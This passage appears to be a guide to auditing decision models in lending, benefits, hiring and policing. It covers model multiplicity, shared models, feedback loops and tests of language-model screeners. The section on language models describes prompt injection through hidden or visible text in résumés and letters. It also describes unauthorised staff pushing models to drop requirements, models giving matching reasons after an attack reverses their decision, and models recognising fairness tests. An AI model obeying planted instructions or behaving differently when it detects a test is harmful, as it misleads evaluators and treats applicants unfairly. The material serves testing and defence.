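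In lending, someone inside the institution can exploit the choice between equally accurate versions of a model. Suppose a manager wants his cousin's loan approved. He trains twenty defensible versions, finds three that approve the cousin, and deploys one of them. He hasn't tampered with the records or the code, and the model is as accurate as before.

In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, Cavus (2026) used software to train up to 20 models on each of nine public credit data sets. Between 45% and 100% of the models for each data set came within 5% of the best one on a standard measure of ranking quality. Cavus then calibrated the models, adjusting their scores so that, for example, about 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 default. Calibration, which lenders usually treat as harmless, reduced disagreement among the models when the original scores were badly calibrated. When the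 scores were already well calibrated, it could increase both the disagreement and the calibration error, especially if a flexible method was fitted to a small sample. The choice of calibration method therefore gives an insider another way to change particular decisions while keeping the overall figures acceptable.

The evaluator should ask the developers for a log of every version they trained and for the rule they used to choose between them. The rule should be dated before they saw the results. She can also check whether the chosen version gives unusually favorable decisions to people connected with the staff who chose it.

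### When many institutions use the same model

An applicant refused by one lender can try another, but this helps her less if both use the same model. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, 8 in every 1,000 creditworthy applicants are refused by all three, compared with 200 if the lenders share a model. Testing a single lender's model cannot reveal this difference, because its error rate is 20% in both cases.

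Institutions share models partly because few can afford to build their own. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), more than 60% of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest American federal agencies use the same service to screen résumés. Lenders that rely on the same bureau's credit score also share a model.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compared commercial systems for recognising images, speech and text, three of each kind, on eleven data sets. All three systems of a kind failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Some inputs may be hard for any system, so the result doesn't prove that shared components caused the failures. The study didn't test lending models, but a regulator with access to several lenders' decisions could make the same comparison for loans.

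Sharing an algorithm can also lower the quality of decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each hire one person. If they share a ranking, the second firm hires the next candidate on the same list, so its choice is subject to the same errors. If each firm has its own ranking, the second firm's choice draws on new information. A shared algorithm can therefore lead to worse hires on average, even when it is more accurate than either firm's own and both firms prefer it.

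Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the fear of exclusion is exaggerated. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, and someone the first firm passes over may be next on the second firm's list. A shared algorithm also makes discrimination easier to trace. And if institutions combine their different algorithms into one, the result can be as good as or better than using them separately, though they doubt that this is practical.

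Their argument about numbers applies less well to loans than to jobs. A lender that accepts everybody above a fixed score has no set number of loans to give out, and Hedden and Raghavan agree that when thresholds are fixed, more people are accepted if lenders use different algorithms. The concern about exclusion is therefore stronger in lending than in hiring. A benefit claimant usually deals with only one agency, so the comparable risk for her is that the same model selects her for investigation year after year.

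### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision is a moral problem only in special circumstances, such as when the same algorithm or different algorithms trained on the same data shut a person out of a broad range of opportunities. On this view, the applicant at 598 has no complaint about arbitrariness if other lenders judge her independently.

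Frohnapfel and colleagues consider arbitrariness highly problematic whenever the consequences for a person are serious. They argue that if equally accurate models give conflicting predictions for the same person, none of them can make a reliable prediction about that person. Marx and colleagues conclude that when a decision about someone depends on which model is chosen, that person should have a say in the choice and be able to contest the result.

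Creel and Hellman's argument is persuasive for an ordinary loan in a competitive market. It is harder to apply to benefits, because a claimant can't take her claim to another agency and the law entitles her to a correct decision, not just a chance of one. Institutions have reason to act in both cases because unstable decisions are often wrong. On Old Adult, the average forest misclassified 17% of people, but the error rate was close to 40% among people for whom agreement between forests was below 75%.

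### Averaging, abstaining and randomising

**Averaging** combines the decisions of many versions of the model by majority vote. If each version has a 60% chance of approving the applicant, a majority of 101 will approve her about 98% of the time. This makes the decision stable when the developers resample the same data, though a new set of past loans could still change it. Averaging does little to stabilize the decision for an applicant whom only half the versions would approve. It also makes decisions harder to explain, because a refusal no longer comes from one set of rules. This is barely a problem for simple scorecards, because the average of several weighted sums is another weighted sum. The lender can therefore average the weights and publish a single scorecard.

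**Abstaining** means the system gives no answer when the versions disagree too much, and a person decides instead. Cooper and colleagues required agreement of at least 75%, so no more than 14 of the 101 versions could dissent. On Old Adult, this cut the error rate from 17% to 8% among the people who still got an answer. When they averaged the models first and then applied the same rule, the system abstained less often, but the error rate was 14%.

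Sending cases to a person takes staff time. On COMPAS, almost half the cases would have gone to a person. A lender that sent 30% of 10,000 applications to its staff would need 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each. One group may also wait longer than another, as men would have on Old Adult. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they see one version's score, the arbitrary choice of that version may influence them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a 2026 field experiment in college admissions, tested for this by randomly assigning which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer saw. An agency could copy this design to check whether the choice of model changes outcomes.

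**Randomising** gives the applicant a 60% chance of approval if 60% of the versions approve her. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) defends such lotteries using the philosopher John Broome's idea that everyone with a claim to a scarce good should have some chance of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that some claims can be stronger than others. If fairness would give two people chances of 90% and 10%, choosing the first person outright is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

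A lottery is cheap to run and can supply labels for people the lender would normally refuse. But people often dislike lotteries, and applicants can game them by applying repeatedly. Someone with a 60% chance of approval on each draw has a 94% chance of at least one approval in three applications, so the lender would have to reuse each person's first draw. Lotteries also make no sense for a benefit that a claimant either is or isn't entitled to.

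Singh and Castillo tested a fourth remedy, giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. Compared with single models trained without the limits on group error rates, this reduced the false positive rate from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of returning prisoners who were missed from 17% to 31%. Among the 1,881 people, that is roughly 200 fewer false alarms and 75 more misses. This rule balanced the two error rates better than the other remedies they compared, including averaging and random choice. But about 55% of the training cases had returned to prison, compared with 29% of the test cases, so the models probably overestimated risk and the rule corrected for it. The rule would be risky for a lender to copy, because an applicant who wants to cheat would need to fool only the most lenient model.

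For loans, the most sensible order is to average the models' outputs first, then send any cases still in dispute to a person. An agency choosing whom to investigate has another option, because it needs to investigate only a limited number of people. It can investigate those whom nearly every model flags and choose the rest at random from all claimants. This would spare many people an investigation that depended on the choice of model.

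## Testing language models that read applications and complaints

The models in the earlier tests take a fixed list of features. A language model, which produces text in response to text, can take a whole letter. Suppose the cleaner writes to explain why she reported some extra shifts late, and a language model decides whether an officer should investigate. Her vocabulary, her spelling and the order of her sentences are all inputs, and no list of features shows which of them affect the decision.

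The letter can also contain instructions. A caseworker would ignore a sentence telling her to close the case, but a language model may follow it, because the model receives both the agency's written prompt and the letter as text. Prompt injection means placing text in a document to influence the language model that reads it. If the model also reads reports from third parties, the hostile neighbour can put such text in his report to push the model towards an investigation.

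### Hidden text in real documents

The best evidence of how often people try this comes from hiring. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used software to check 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ and found hidden text in 2,030 of them, or about 1%. An applicant can hide text by matching its colour to the background, making it too small to read, or placing it outside the visible page. A recruiter won't see it, but software that extracts the text from the file passes it to the model.

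In more than 90% of these résumés, the hidden text was content such as lists of skills or requirements copied from the job advertisement, with no instructions. Some applicants were already doing this in 2019, before employers commonly used language models, probably to fool keyword searches. In the collection with the longest history, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. Explicit instructions appeared in about 4 to 11 of every 10,000 résumés, so an evaluator who looks only for instructions will miss most of the manipulation.

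Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two detectors found only 5 and 7 of the 100. The third found 87, but fewer than 1% of the résumés it flagged had hidden text, so it must have flagged more than 8,700 of the 10,000.

A better check compares what a person sees with what the machine extracts:

1. Convert each page into an image, which shows what a human reader would see.
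2. Extract the text from the file with the software that the live system uses.
3. Have a model that can read images list any extracted text that does not appear on the page.
4. Have a person look at the listed text before anyone accuses the applicant of cheating.

Zhang and colleagues tested the first three steps, along with a faster method that measures font size and contrast and sends only suspicious passages to a language model. When both methods flagged a résumé, the hidden text was genuine in all 100 cases they checked by hand. When only one method flagged it, the hidden text was genuine in 60% of cases for the faster method and 48% for the image comparison. The fourth step matters because the false alarms included watermarks, decorative text and visible text that the image-reading model wrongly reported as hidden.

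The 1% figure is uncertain. It comes from the faster method, and about 14% of that method's flags were false alarms, which would leave about 1,750 genuine cases. Both methods may also have missed some cases. The researchers found no hidden text in a sample of 100 résumés that both methods had passed, but the sample was so small that up to 3% of all such résumés could still contain it. They did not test whether the hidden text changed any hiring decision.

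These figures come from résumés and may not hold for loans or benefits. Loan applicants upload similar files and have a similar motive, but a benefits claimant who photographs her payslip sends a picture with no hidden text layer, and she may fear a fraud penalty more than a job applicant fears rejection. An agency can check by running the same comparison on its own past files. The slower method cost about 1.3 US cents per résumé. The agency could also give the model only the text that software reads from the page images, which would remove most hidden text but leave any visible instructions.

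### Whether manipulation still pays when others do it

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini rank ten artificial résumés with the same experience for an IT support job. Adding a sentence of unsupported praise to one résumé moved it up an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.6 with GPT-4o-mini. Adding an instruction to prefer the candidate moved it up an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini.

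The advantage shrank as more candidates used the same trick. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it was close to zero once about 80% of them did. Much of this drop follows from how rankings work. One candidate can rise only if others fall, so candidates who all add the same sentence can't all move up.

This limit does not protect a lender that accepts everyone above a fixed score, because the same added sentence could help every applicant who uses it. An agency that investigates a fixed number of people is closer to the hiring experiment, because a claimant who lowers her score enough to avoid investigation moves somebody else onto the list.

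Weaker candidates can also overtake stronger ones. In pools where half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five, an added instruction moved a five-year candidate up an average of 6.5 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. The experiment covered only one job and two models, so the size of the effect will probably differ in a lender's own system.

### Separating evidence from instructions

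An institution can try to show the model which text is evidence. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested several ways of doing this on four models that anyone can download. They placed instructions at the top, middle or end of résumés. Without protection, three of the four models frequently followed these instructions.

The simplest defence was a warning in the prompt to treat the résumé only as content. A stronger one, called datamarking, also replaced the spaces in the résumé with a special character, so that all of the applicant's text looked different from the employer's. Roy and colleagues report that such defences can cut the success rate of these attacks from about 96% to below 6%. The warning alone stopped every attack on GPT-OSS-120B, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following instructions in the résumé even with datamarking. A supplier's test of a defence on one model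 is therefore weak evidence that it works on another.

Staff can attack the system too. Roy and colleagues had an unauthorised user ask the models to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. The models complied 65% of the time when the prompt contained only the hiring rule. Adding a rule about who could make exceptions reduced this to 6%, and also marking the user's request reduced it to about 1%. A model that refused every exception would look just as secure, so the evaluator should also check that authorised staff can still make one. Because a rule in a prompt can fail, ordinary software should verify who is asking and block changes they aren't authorised to make.

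The evaluator can't count on the model's written reasons to reveal an attack. Roy and colleagues found new problems in the reasons in all 93 cases where an attack reversed the decision. In one example, the model changed its assessment from "not met" to "met" and gave reasons to match. Someone who read only the reasons would see nothing wrong, so the evaluator has to compare them with the document.

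### When the wording changes but the facts don't

Complainants have to choose their words even when they aren't trying to manipulate anything. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) measured how much that choice matters, using complaints from the public database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, each rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles meant to suggest different ages, places, levels of education and social positions.

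Three systems then chose between no action, a correction without payment, and money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each gave a single answer. The third, Jev, gave a probability for each remedy, and Priest set its threshold so that it awarded money as often as the GPT model he was comparing it with.

When Priest compared two versions of the same complaint, the decision whether to award money differed 3.8% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% for GPT-5-mini and 2.6% to 3.3% for Jev. These differences are large relative to how rarely money was awarded. GPT-4o-mini awarded it to 8.6% of the versions, so if one version of a complaint won money, another version would be denied it about 22% of the time (half of 3.8%, divided by 8.6%). For GPT-5-mini the figure is about 28%.

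The gaps between groups were much smaller. Older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded 0.5 percentage points. Measuring only these gaps can miss most of the changed decisions, because gains and losses cancel out. Suppose, as an invented example, that rewriting 1,000 complaints in a more educated style wins money for 21 people and loses it for 17. The decision changes for 38 people (3.8%), but the gap between groups is only 4 in 1,000, or 0.4 percentage points.

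Priest used several controls to find out where the differences came from. For Jev, he measured how many percentage points of probability moved between remedies, on average, after each kind of change:

| What changed | Probability moved, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing (Jev scored the same text again) | 2.1 |
| Order of the possible remedies reversed | 5.8 |
| New wording in the same style | 9.1 |
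| New wording in a different style | 9.2 |

Rewording a complaint in the same style changed the answer almost as much as changing the style did, so the social group that the writing suggested explains very little of the instability. In a fuller analysis, group effects that appeared in both sets of rewrites accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in answers between versions of the same complaint, while the model that did the rewriting accounted for 47%.

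The rewrites might also have accidentally changed the facts. Two other language models checked a sample and flagged 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites for changes that could affect the remedy, though they seldom flagged the same ones. Among rewrites that neither model flagged, GPT-4o-mini's decisions still differed 4.7% of the time, compared with 5.0% for all rewrites of the same complaints. Altered facts therefore don't seem to explain most of the differences.

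As a final control, Priest changed the facts in the complaints. One edit added a documented bank error and a loss, and another made the problem the customer's own fault. The difference between each system's outputs for these two versions was 49 to 387 times as large as its largest style gap. Without this control, small style gaps could have meant that the complaints had little effect on the outputs at all.

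### Rewriting everything in one style

If style affects decisions, one remedy is to have a model rewrite every complaint in the same plain, polite style first. When Priest tried this on 500 of the complaints, it cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its social-status gap by 87%. Those gaps were associated mainly with vocabulary, grammar, politeness and similar features of the writing, which rewriting made more alike.

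For Jev, rewriting reversed the age and education gaps, so younger and less educated styles did slightly better. Priest doesn't establish why. The standard versions kept some of the original differences in vocabulary, and Jev may have responded to these differently once the rest of the writing was uniform.

Rewriting text in a standard style did not clearly make individual decisions more consistent in either system. This makes sense, because the standard version is only one possible wording, and another could lead to a different decision. Taking a majority vote across three standard styles helped only a little. The chance that two versions got different decisions about money fell from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev.

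An institution that rewrites complaints into a standard style should also give caseworkers the originals, since rewriting can remove signs of distress. It should repeat the whole test after adding the rewriting step. Priest's styles were artificial and didn't include dialects or the writing of people who learned English as a second language, so an institution should add examples that resemble the letters it receives.

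### Separating the effect of wording from chance

A language model can give different answers to exactly the same text, so an evaluator who sees two answers to two wordings doesn't yet know that the wording caused the difference. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, provide a way to separate the causes. They divide the variance of a model's answers into three parts:

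total variance = variance between meanings + variance between wordings of the same meaning + variance between repeats of the same wording.

Suppose a model scores two benefit claims, each in two wordings, several times. The strong claim averages 70 in one wording and 60 in the other, and the weak claim averages 40 and 30. Repeated scores of the same wording have a standard deviation of 5. Across both wordings, the claims average 65 and 35, so the variance between claims is 225. The variance between wordings of the same claim is 25, and so is the variance between repeats. The facts of the claims therefore account for 82% of the total variance, and wording and chance for 9% each.

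These shares depend on which claims the evaluator chooses. If the two claims had averaged 52 and 48, with the same effects of wording and chance, the facts would account for only 7%. A supplier could make a model look stable by testing only very strong and very weak claims. The evaluator should include many claims near the threshold and report both the shares and how often decisions flip.

The evaluator should also vary the wording of the agency's question to the model. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, gave 23 models 14 ethical dilemmas in four phrasings, some of which asked whether a person should not do something. They converted the answers so that agreeing with "should" and disagreeing with "should not" counted as the same position. The share of answers in favour of the action still differed by an average of 52 percentage points between the most and least favourable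 phrasing, and models were least consistent on financial and business dilemmas. Two of the phrasings arguably ask a slightly different question, so this average may be too high. The dilemmas also weren't real applications, but the test is easy to adapt. The evaluator can ask the model whether to approve each claim and, separately, whether to refuse it, then count the contradictions.

### Whether names and list order change the result

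An audit for bias often applies the attribute-swap test to applicants' names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did this on a large scale, with 40,726 requests to five recent models about hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons between demographic groups, and none remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. (Without a correction, about two of 36 would look significant by chance.)

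The study could have missed some important differences. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings to test whether their analysis would detect them. It measured an added gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. In the rankings of loan applicants, they could not rule out a penalty as large as the 0.067 places found in an earlier study of charitable aid. For the 1-to-5 ratings, they could rule out effects as large as the one in the earlier study.

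The order of the list also affected the rankings. The first applicant gained 0.11 places on average. In standard deviations, this was nearly twice the largest demographic effect, but the difference was too uncertain to conclude that position mattered more. Roy and colleagues' audit found the opposite bias. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. Because the direction of the bias varies, an institution can't use a standard correction for order and has to test its own model with its own lists.

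Models also recognised the usual form of the test. Vohra and Ravikiran questioned the models after they had ranked four applications that were identical except for the names, and the models nearly always identified the request as a fairness test. They had ranked all the applicants equally, but they did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so an equal ranking of otherwise identical applications doesn't show whether a model is hiding a bias.

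Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test. They gave the four applicants different qualifications and arranged the sets so that each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. When the models described these requests in their own words, they called only 2% of them fairness tests. In a multiple-choice question, they chose "fairness test" for 70%, but also for 74% of similar sets with no racial contrast, so the question probably prompted that answer.

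### Why other studies do find bias

Other researchers have found demographic effects in similar tasks. Priest cites a mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues that reported disparities between otherwise identical applicants. He also cites work by Hofmann and colleagues in which models judged speakers of African American English more harshly, but not when the text mentioned race explicitly. A test that changes only names would miss this dialect effect.

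*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) shows how a model can pass a test on names and still carry a risk of bias. The two Bank of England researchers gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. It approved 27.27% of those with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The researchers calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two groups. When they added a strongly amplified version of this difference to the model's activity as it processed approved applications with white-associated names, the model reversed almost all the approvals. The opposite change had little effect on refused applications with Black-associated names.

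No applicant can alter a model's internal activity, so this does not show that the model discriminates in normal use. Changing the prompt is a more practical way to make it discriminate. Tripathy and Buckmann had another language model search for prompts that would widen the gap without openly asking for racial bias. The most damaging prompt produced approval rates of 37.6% for white-associated names and 10.0% for Black-associated names. Other prompts produced much smaller gaps, in one case less than 2 percentage points. The prompts generally favoured applicants who fitted the pattern of past successful borrowers, and the two that caused the widest gaps also told the model to consider names. A lender can remove names from applications, but it should still review and test each change to the prompt.

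Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used a related method on simulated decisions in court cases, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. They removed explicit references to a protected characteristic, such as gender, and varied the model's internal representation of it. They report that this substantially affected the model's answers, even in some settings where tests that only change the text found little or no bias.

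These results don't contradict Vohra and Ravikiran's. Changing a name tests one weak signal of race or gender, while changing the model's internals tests what could happen if the model picked up a stronger signal, perhaps from someone's dialect, school or district. For a deployment decision, the evaluator should give most weight to tests on realistic documents. If the supplier gives her access to the model, she can use internal tests to choose which signals to try next.

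### A test protocol

The evaluator can combine these tests on a few hundred past cases, with extra cases near the threshold:

1. **Fix the exact system.** Use the same model version, prompt, text extraction, answer format and threshold as the live system will use. In Roy and colleagues' audit, removing three required qualifications lowered one model's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but when they asked it for a yes or no, it still shortlisted the candidate every time. A test of the scores would have missed this.
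2. **Repeat.** Submit each unchanged case at least five times. The disagreement between these answers is the baseline for the tests that follow.
3. **Change the order.** Reverse the list of possible answers and the order of attached documents. If the model compares people, move each person through every position.
4. **Reword.** Make several versions in the same style and several in different styles, and have a person check that the facts match. Kunievsky and Evans made theirs by translating text through several languages and back into English. Ask the agency's question in both directions as well.
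5. **Edit relevant facts.** Strengthen and weaken each case, and check that the decision moves in the right direction. A model that ignores the letter would pass every other test of stability.
6. **Compare groups.** Vary names and other signals, and mix in cases of different quality so that the test looks like ordinary work.
7. **Plant disparities.** In a copy of the results, turn some approvals for one group into refusals, so that its approval rate falls by one percentage point, and run the analysis again. If the analysis doesn't find the gap, it could not have found a real one of that size.
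8. **Add manipulated documents.** Put hidden content, visible instructions and unsupported praise in every kind of document that reaches the model, including letters from third parties. Test requests from authorised and unauthorised staff too.

The comparison between groups needs far more cases than the other tests. If changing the name changes the decision in 4% of pairs, an evaluator with 1,000 pairs from different cases can measure the gap between groups only to within about 1.2 percentage points. She needs about 6,100 pairs to measure it to within 0.5 points.

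The tester should report the share of people whose decision changed separately from the gaps between groups, because a fix for one may not reduce the other. If the supplier updates the model or the agency edits the prompt, the results no longer describe the system in use, and she has to run the tests again.

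## Testing whether acting on predictions distorts the data that follow

Test results can also go out of date when nobody has changed the model. An institution that acts on predictions changes what it later records, and it creates a feedback loop when it retrains and evaluates the model on those records. The tests described so far take the data as given, so they can't reveal this loop.

Policing is the clearest case. Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, but the police have 60 offences on record in North and 40 in South. Each day a model sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and the patrol records one offence wherever it goes. After 100 days, the police have 160 offences on record in North and still 40 in South. North's share of recorded crime has risen from 60% to 80%, though both districts still have the same amount of crime.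 The model also looks highly accurate, because every day it predicted an offence in North and the police recorded one there.

Under a less extreme rule, the patrol visits each district in proportion to its record. The expected record after 100 days is then 120 to 80, and North's share stays at 60% on average however long this continues. If the police toss a coin each morning instead, the expected record is 110 to 90 after 100 days and 560 to 540 after 1,000, so the imbalance slowly fades.

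### Simulations of the loop

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac studied this problem by applying the published algorithm of PredPol, an American company that sold predictions to police forces, to drug crime in Oakland, California. The algorithm is based on models of earthquakes and aftershocks, so each recorded crime raises an area's predicted rate for a while. They used a national health survey and an artificial population resembling Oakland's to estimate that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere. When they ran the algorithm on police records for each day of 2011, it targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal.

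That result shows an algorithm repeating a bias in its data, but not a feedback loop, because the simulation assumed extra patrols found no extra crime. In a second run, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols and fed the increased counts back into it. The algorithm then predicted, with steadily increasing confidence, that crime was concentrated in the places it had already picked.

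The Markup (2021) pointed out that no police force acted on these predictions. The estimates also place drug use near users' homes, but people may use drugs elsewhere. HRDAG, a group that applies statistics to human rights, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback loop doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates, because even a representative record becomes unrepresentative once targeted patrols add to it.

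Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop with an urn that holds a red ball for every offence on record in one district and a black ball for every offence on record in the other. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they find an offence, they add another ball of that colour. When the two districts have equal crime, the share of red balls settles at a value that depends on luck and on the starting numbers. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, the red share will end up between about 50% and 69% in 95% of cases, with no tendency to move towards the correct 50%.

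Unequal crime rates make the problem worse. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol finds an offence on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the second district, even though its fair share would be 52% (11 out of 21). This can take a very long time. Starting from 50 balls of each colour, the second district would typically need about 7,000 recorded offences to reach a 60% share and more than a trillion to reach 90%. An evaluator should therefore be more concerned about larger differences in crime rates and about models that quickly discard old records. With Oakland's estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and 1% of the balls removed each day, within 1,000 days the simulated urn moved towards sending all patrols to the area with more incidents.

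### Discovered and reported offences

A burglary victim usually calls the police whether or not there is a patrol nearby. Drug possession tends to enter the record only when an officer searches somebody. Reports from victims therefore keep arriving from places the police don't patrol, and they hold the loop back. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for a mixture of reported and discovered offences. Applied to the districts with rates of 10% and 11%, it gives these long-run results:

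| Weight of victims' reports in the data | Share of patrols sent to the 11% district |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% |

Even a few reports prevent the runaway, but the distortion disappears completely only when the model ignores what patrols discover.

The formula assumes that people in both districts are equally likely to report a crime. If two districts have the same burglary rate, but residents report 60% of burglaries in one and 30% in the other, a model trained only on reports will estimate a rate twice as high in the first. Patrols then go to the wrong place even without a feedback loop. Policing can also change how willing people are to call. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites a study of New York in which more police use of force in a neighbourhood led to fewer calls to the city's general help line.

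Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If patrols spend 90% of their time in North and 10% in South, they should discover nine crimes in North for every one in South even if crime is equal. Before retraining, the police therefore drop 90% of the discoveries from North and 10% of those from South, but keep all victims' reports. If patrols discovered 90 crimes in North and 10 in South, nine would remain for each district. Alternatively, the police can keep every discovery and divide each district's count by its share of patrol time, which gives 100 for both (90/0.9 and 10/0.1).

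With the correction, the predictions of PredPol's algorithm fluctuated around the correct ratio in 300 simulated years, whereas without it they varied wildly from one run to the next.

The correction needs a record of how each offence came to the attention of the police, which some forces don't keep in usable form. It also fails if a district gets no patrols, like South in the first example, because there are no discoveries to weight. And if officers search more people per hour in North than in South, the corrected data will still exaggerate crime in North.

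### The field trial in Los Angeles

Developers of predictive policing reply that most systems learn from crimes the public reports, so drug arrests are an unfair test. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, support this with data from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Each day officers received a map marked with 20 boxes, 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the map showed boxes chosen by an algorithm or by a human analyst, and the officers didn't know which. The algorithm used only the place and time of reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars.

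At average patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) notes that developers of the software co-wrote the original report on the trial, and that another field experiment with predicted high-risk blocks found no reduction in property crime.

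Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of the people arrested between the algorithm's days and the other days. On the algorithm's days, total arrests in the divisions were the same or slightly lower, but arrests inside the boxes were about twice as high. The researchers attribute this increase to the higher crime rate in those boxes, since arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third (8.5% compared with 14.9%).

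This is better evidence about real policing than any simulation, but the comparison was with analysts who also sent officers to suspected hot spots. If both methods led to biased arrests, the trial would show no difference. It also couldn't measure a slow feedback loop well, because the two kinds of day alternated in the same divisions, and crimes recorded on one day were added to the data available the next. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches, and that pessimism may be warranted if a model uses arrests or offences that depend on officers' discretion. The doubling of arrests inside the boxes supports this warning, because a model trained on arrests would have counted the additional arrests as more crime there.

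PredPol also argued that its algorithm was fair because it used no data on race. Lum and Isaac's simulation used none either, and it still produced unequal patrols, because location carried much of the same information. A team led by one of PredPol's founders estimated in 2018 that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The team could reduce the gap by giving up some accuracy, and thought the adjusted predictions might still be better than human ones. This comparison with human predictions is the defenders' best point, because police forces without software also rely on biased records. A force therefore has to compare the model with its present method as well as with an ideal one.

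### How well deployed tools predicted

A tool's hit rate is hard to measure once the police act on its predictions. A patrol may prevent the predicted crime, which makes a good prediction look wrong, or discover an offence that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, which makes a poor prediction look right. Data from Plainfield, New Jersey, are unusually free of these distortions because the police there bought the software but hardly used it. Officers visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, apparently by coincidence.

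The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared PredPol's predictions for February to December 2018 with crime reports. PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, made about 80 predictions a day. The Markup excluded locations that officers had visited and counted a prediction as correct if somebody reported that type of crime in the predicted box during the same shift of about 11 hours. It enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses.

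| Type of crime | Share of predictions that were correct | Reported crimes that the software anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 0.6% (32 of 5,722) | 20 of 139 |
| Burglary | 0.1% | 8 of 116 |
| All predicted types | Under 0.5% | 34 of 336 |

The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than choosing locations at random. That seems too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 465 boxes of that size, and a box chosen at random for one shift would have contained a reported robbery or assault about 0.05% of the time. The software did about twelve times better for those crimes, but only two or three times better for burglary.

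Random boxes are a weak baseline, however, because crime clusters and officers know where. A Seattle study cited by The Markup found that half of all reported incidents over 14 years occurred on 4.5% of the city's blocks. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which also dropped the software, wrote that many officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. The evaluator should ask whether the software predicts crime better than a map of the blocks with the most reported incidents last year. Even if it does, officers who followed its robbery predictions in Plainfield would have found no reported robbery or assault at 994 of every 1,000 locations.

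In March 2013, Chicago police made a list of 426 people thought to be at high risk of gun violence. The model counted the homicide victims among the people each person had been arrested with, and among the people those people had been arrested with. Police staff then adjusted the selection. Saunders and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, compared the people on the list with people who were not on it, matched on criminal history, age, risk score and other characteristics.

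Over the next year, 405 people were killed in Chicago, and 3 of them were on the list. That is 0.7% of the people listed, a far higher rate than in the city as a whole. People on the list were no less likely to be killed or shot than the comparison group, perhaps because district commanders had little guidance on how to help them. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this figure is based on only nine people. The police told the researchers that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting.

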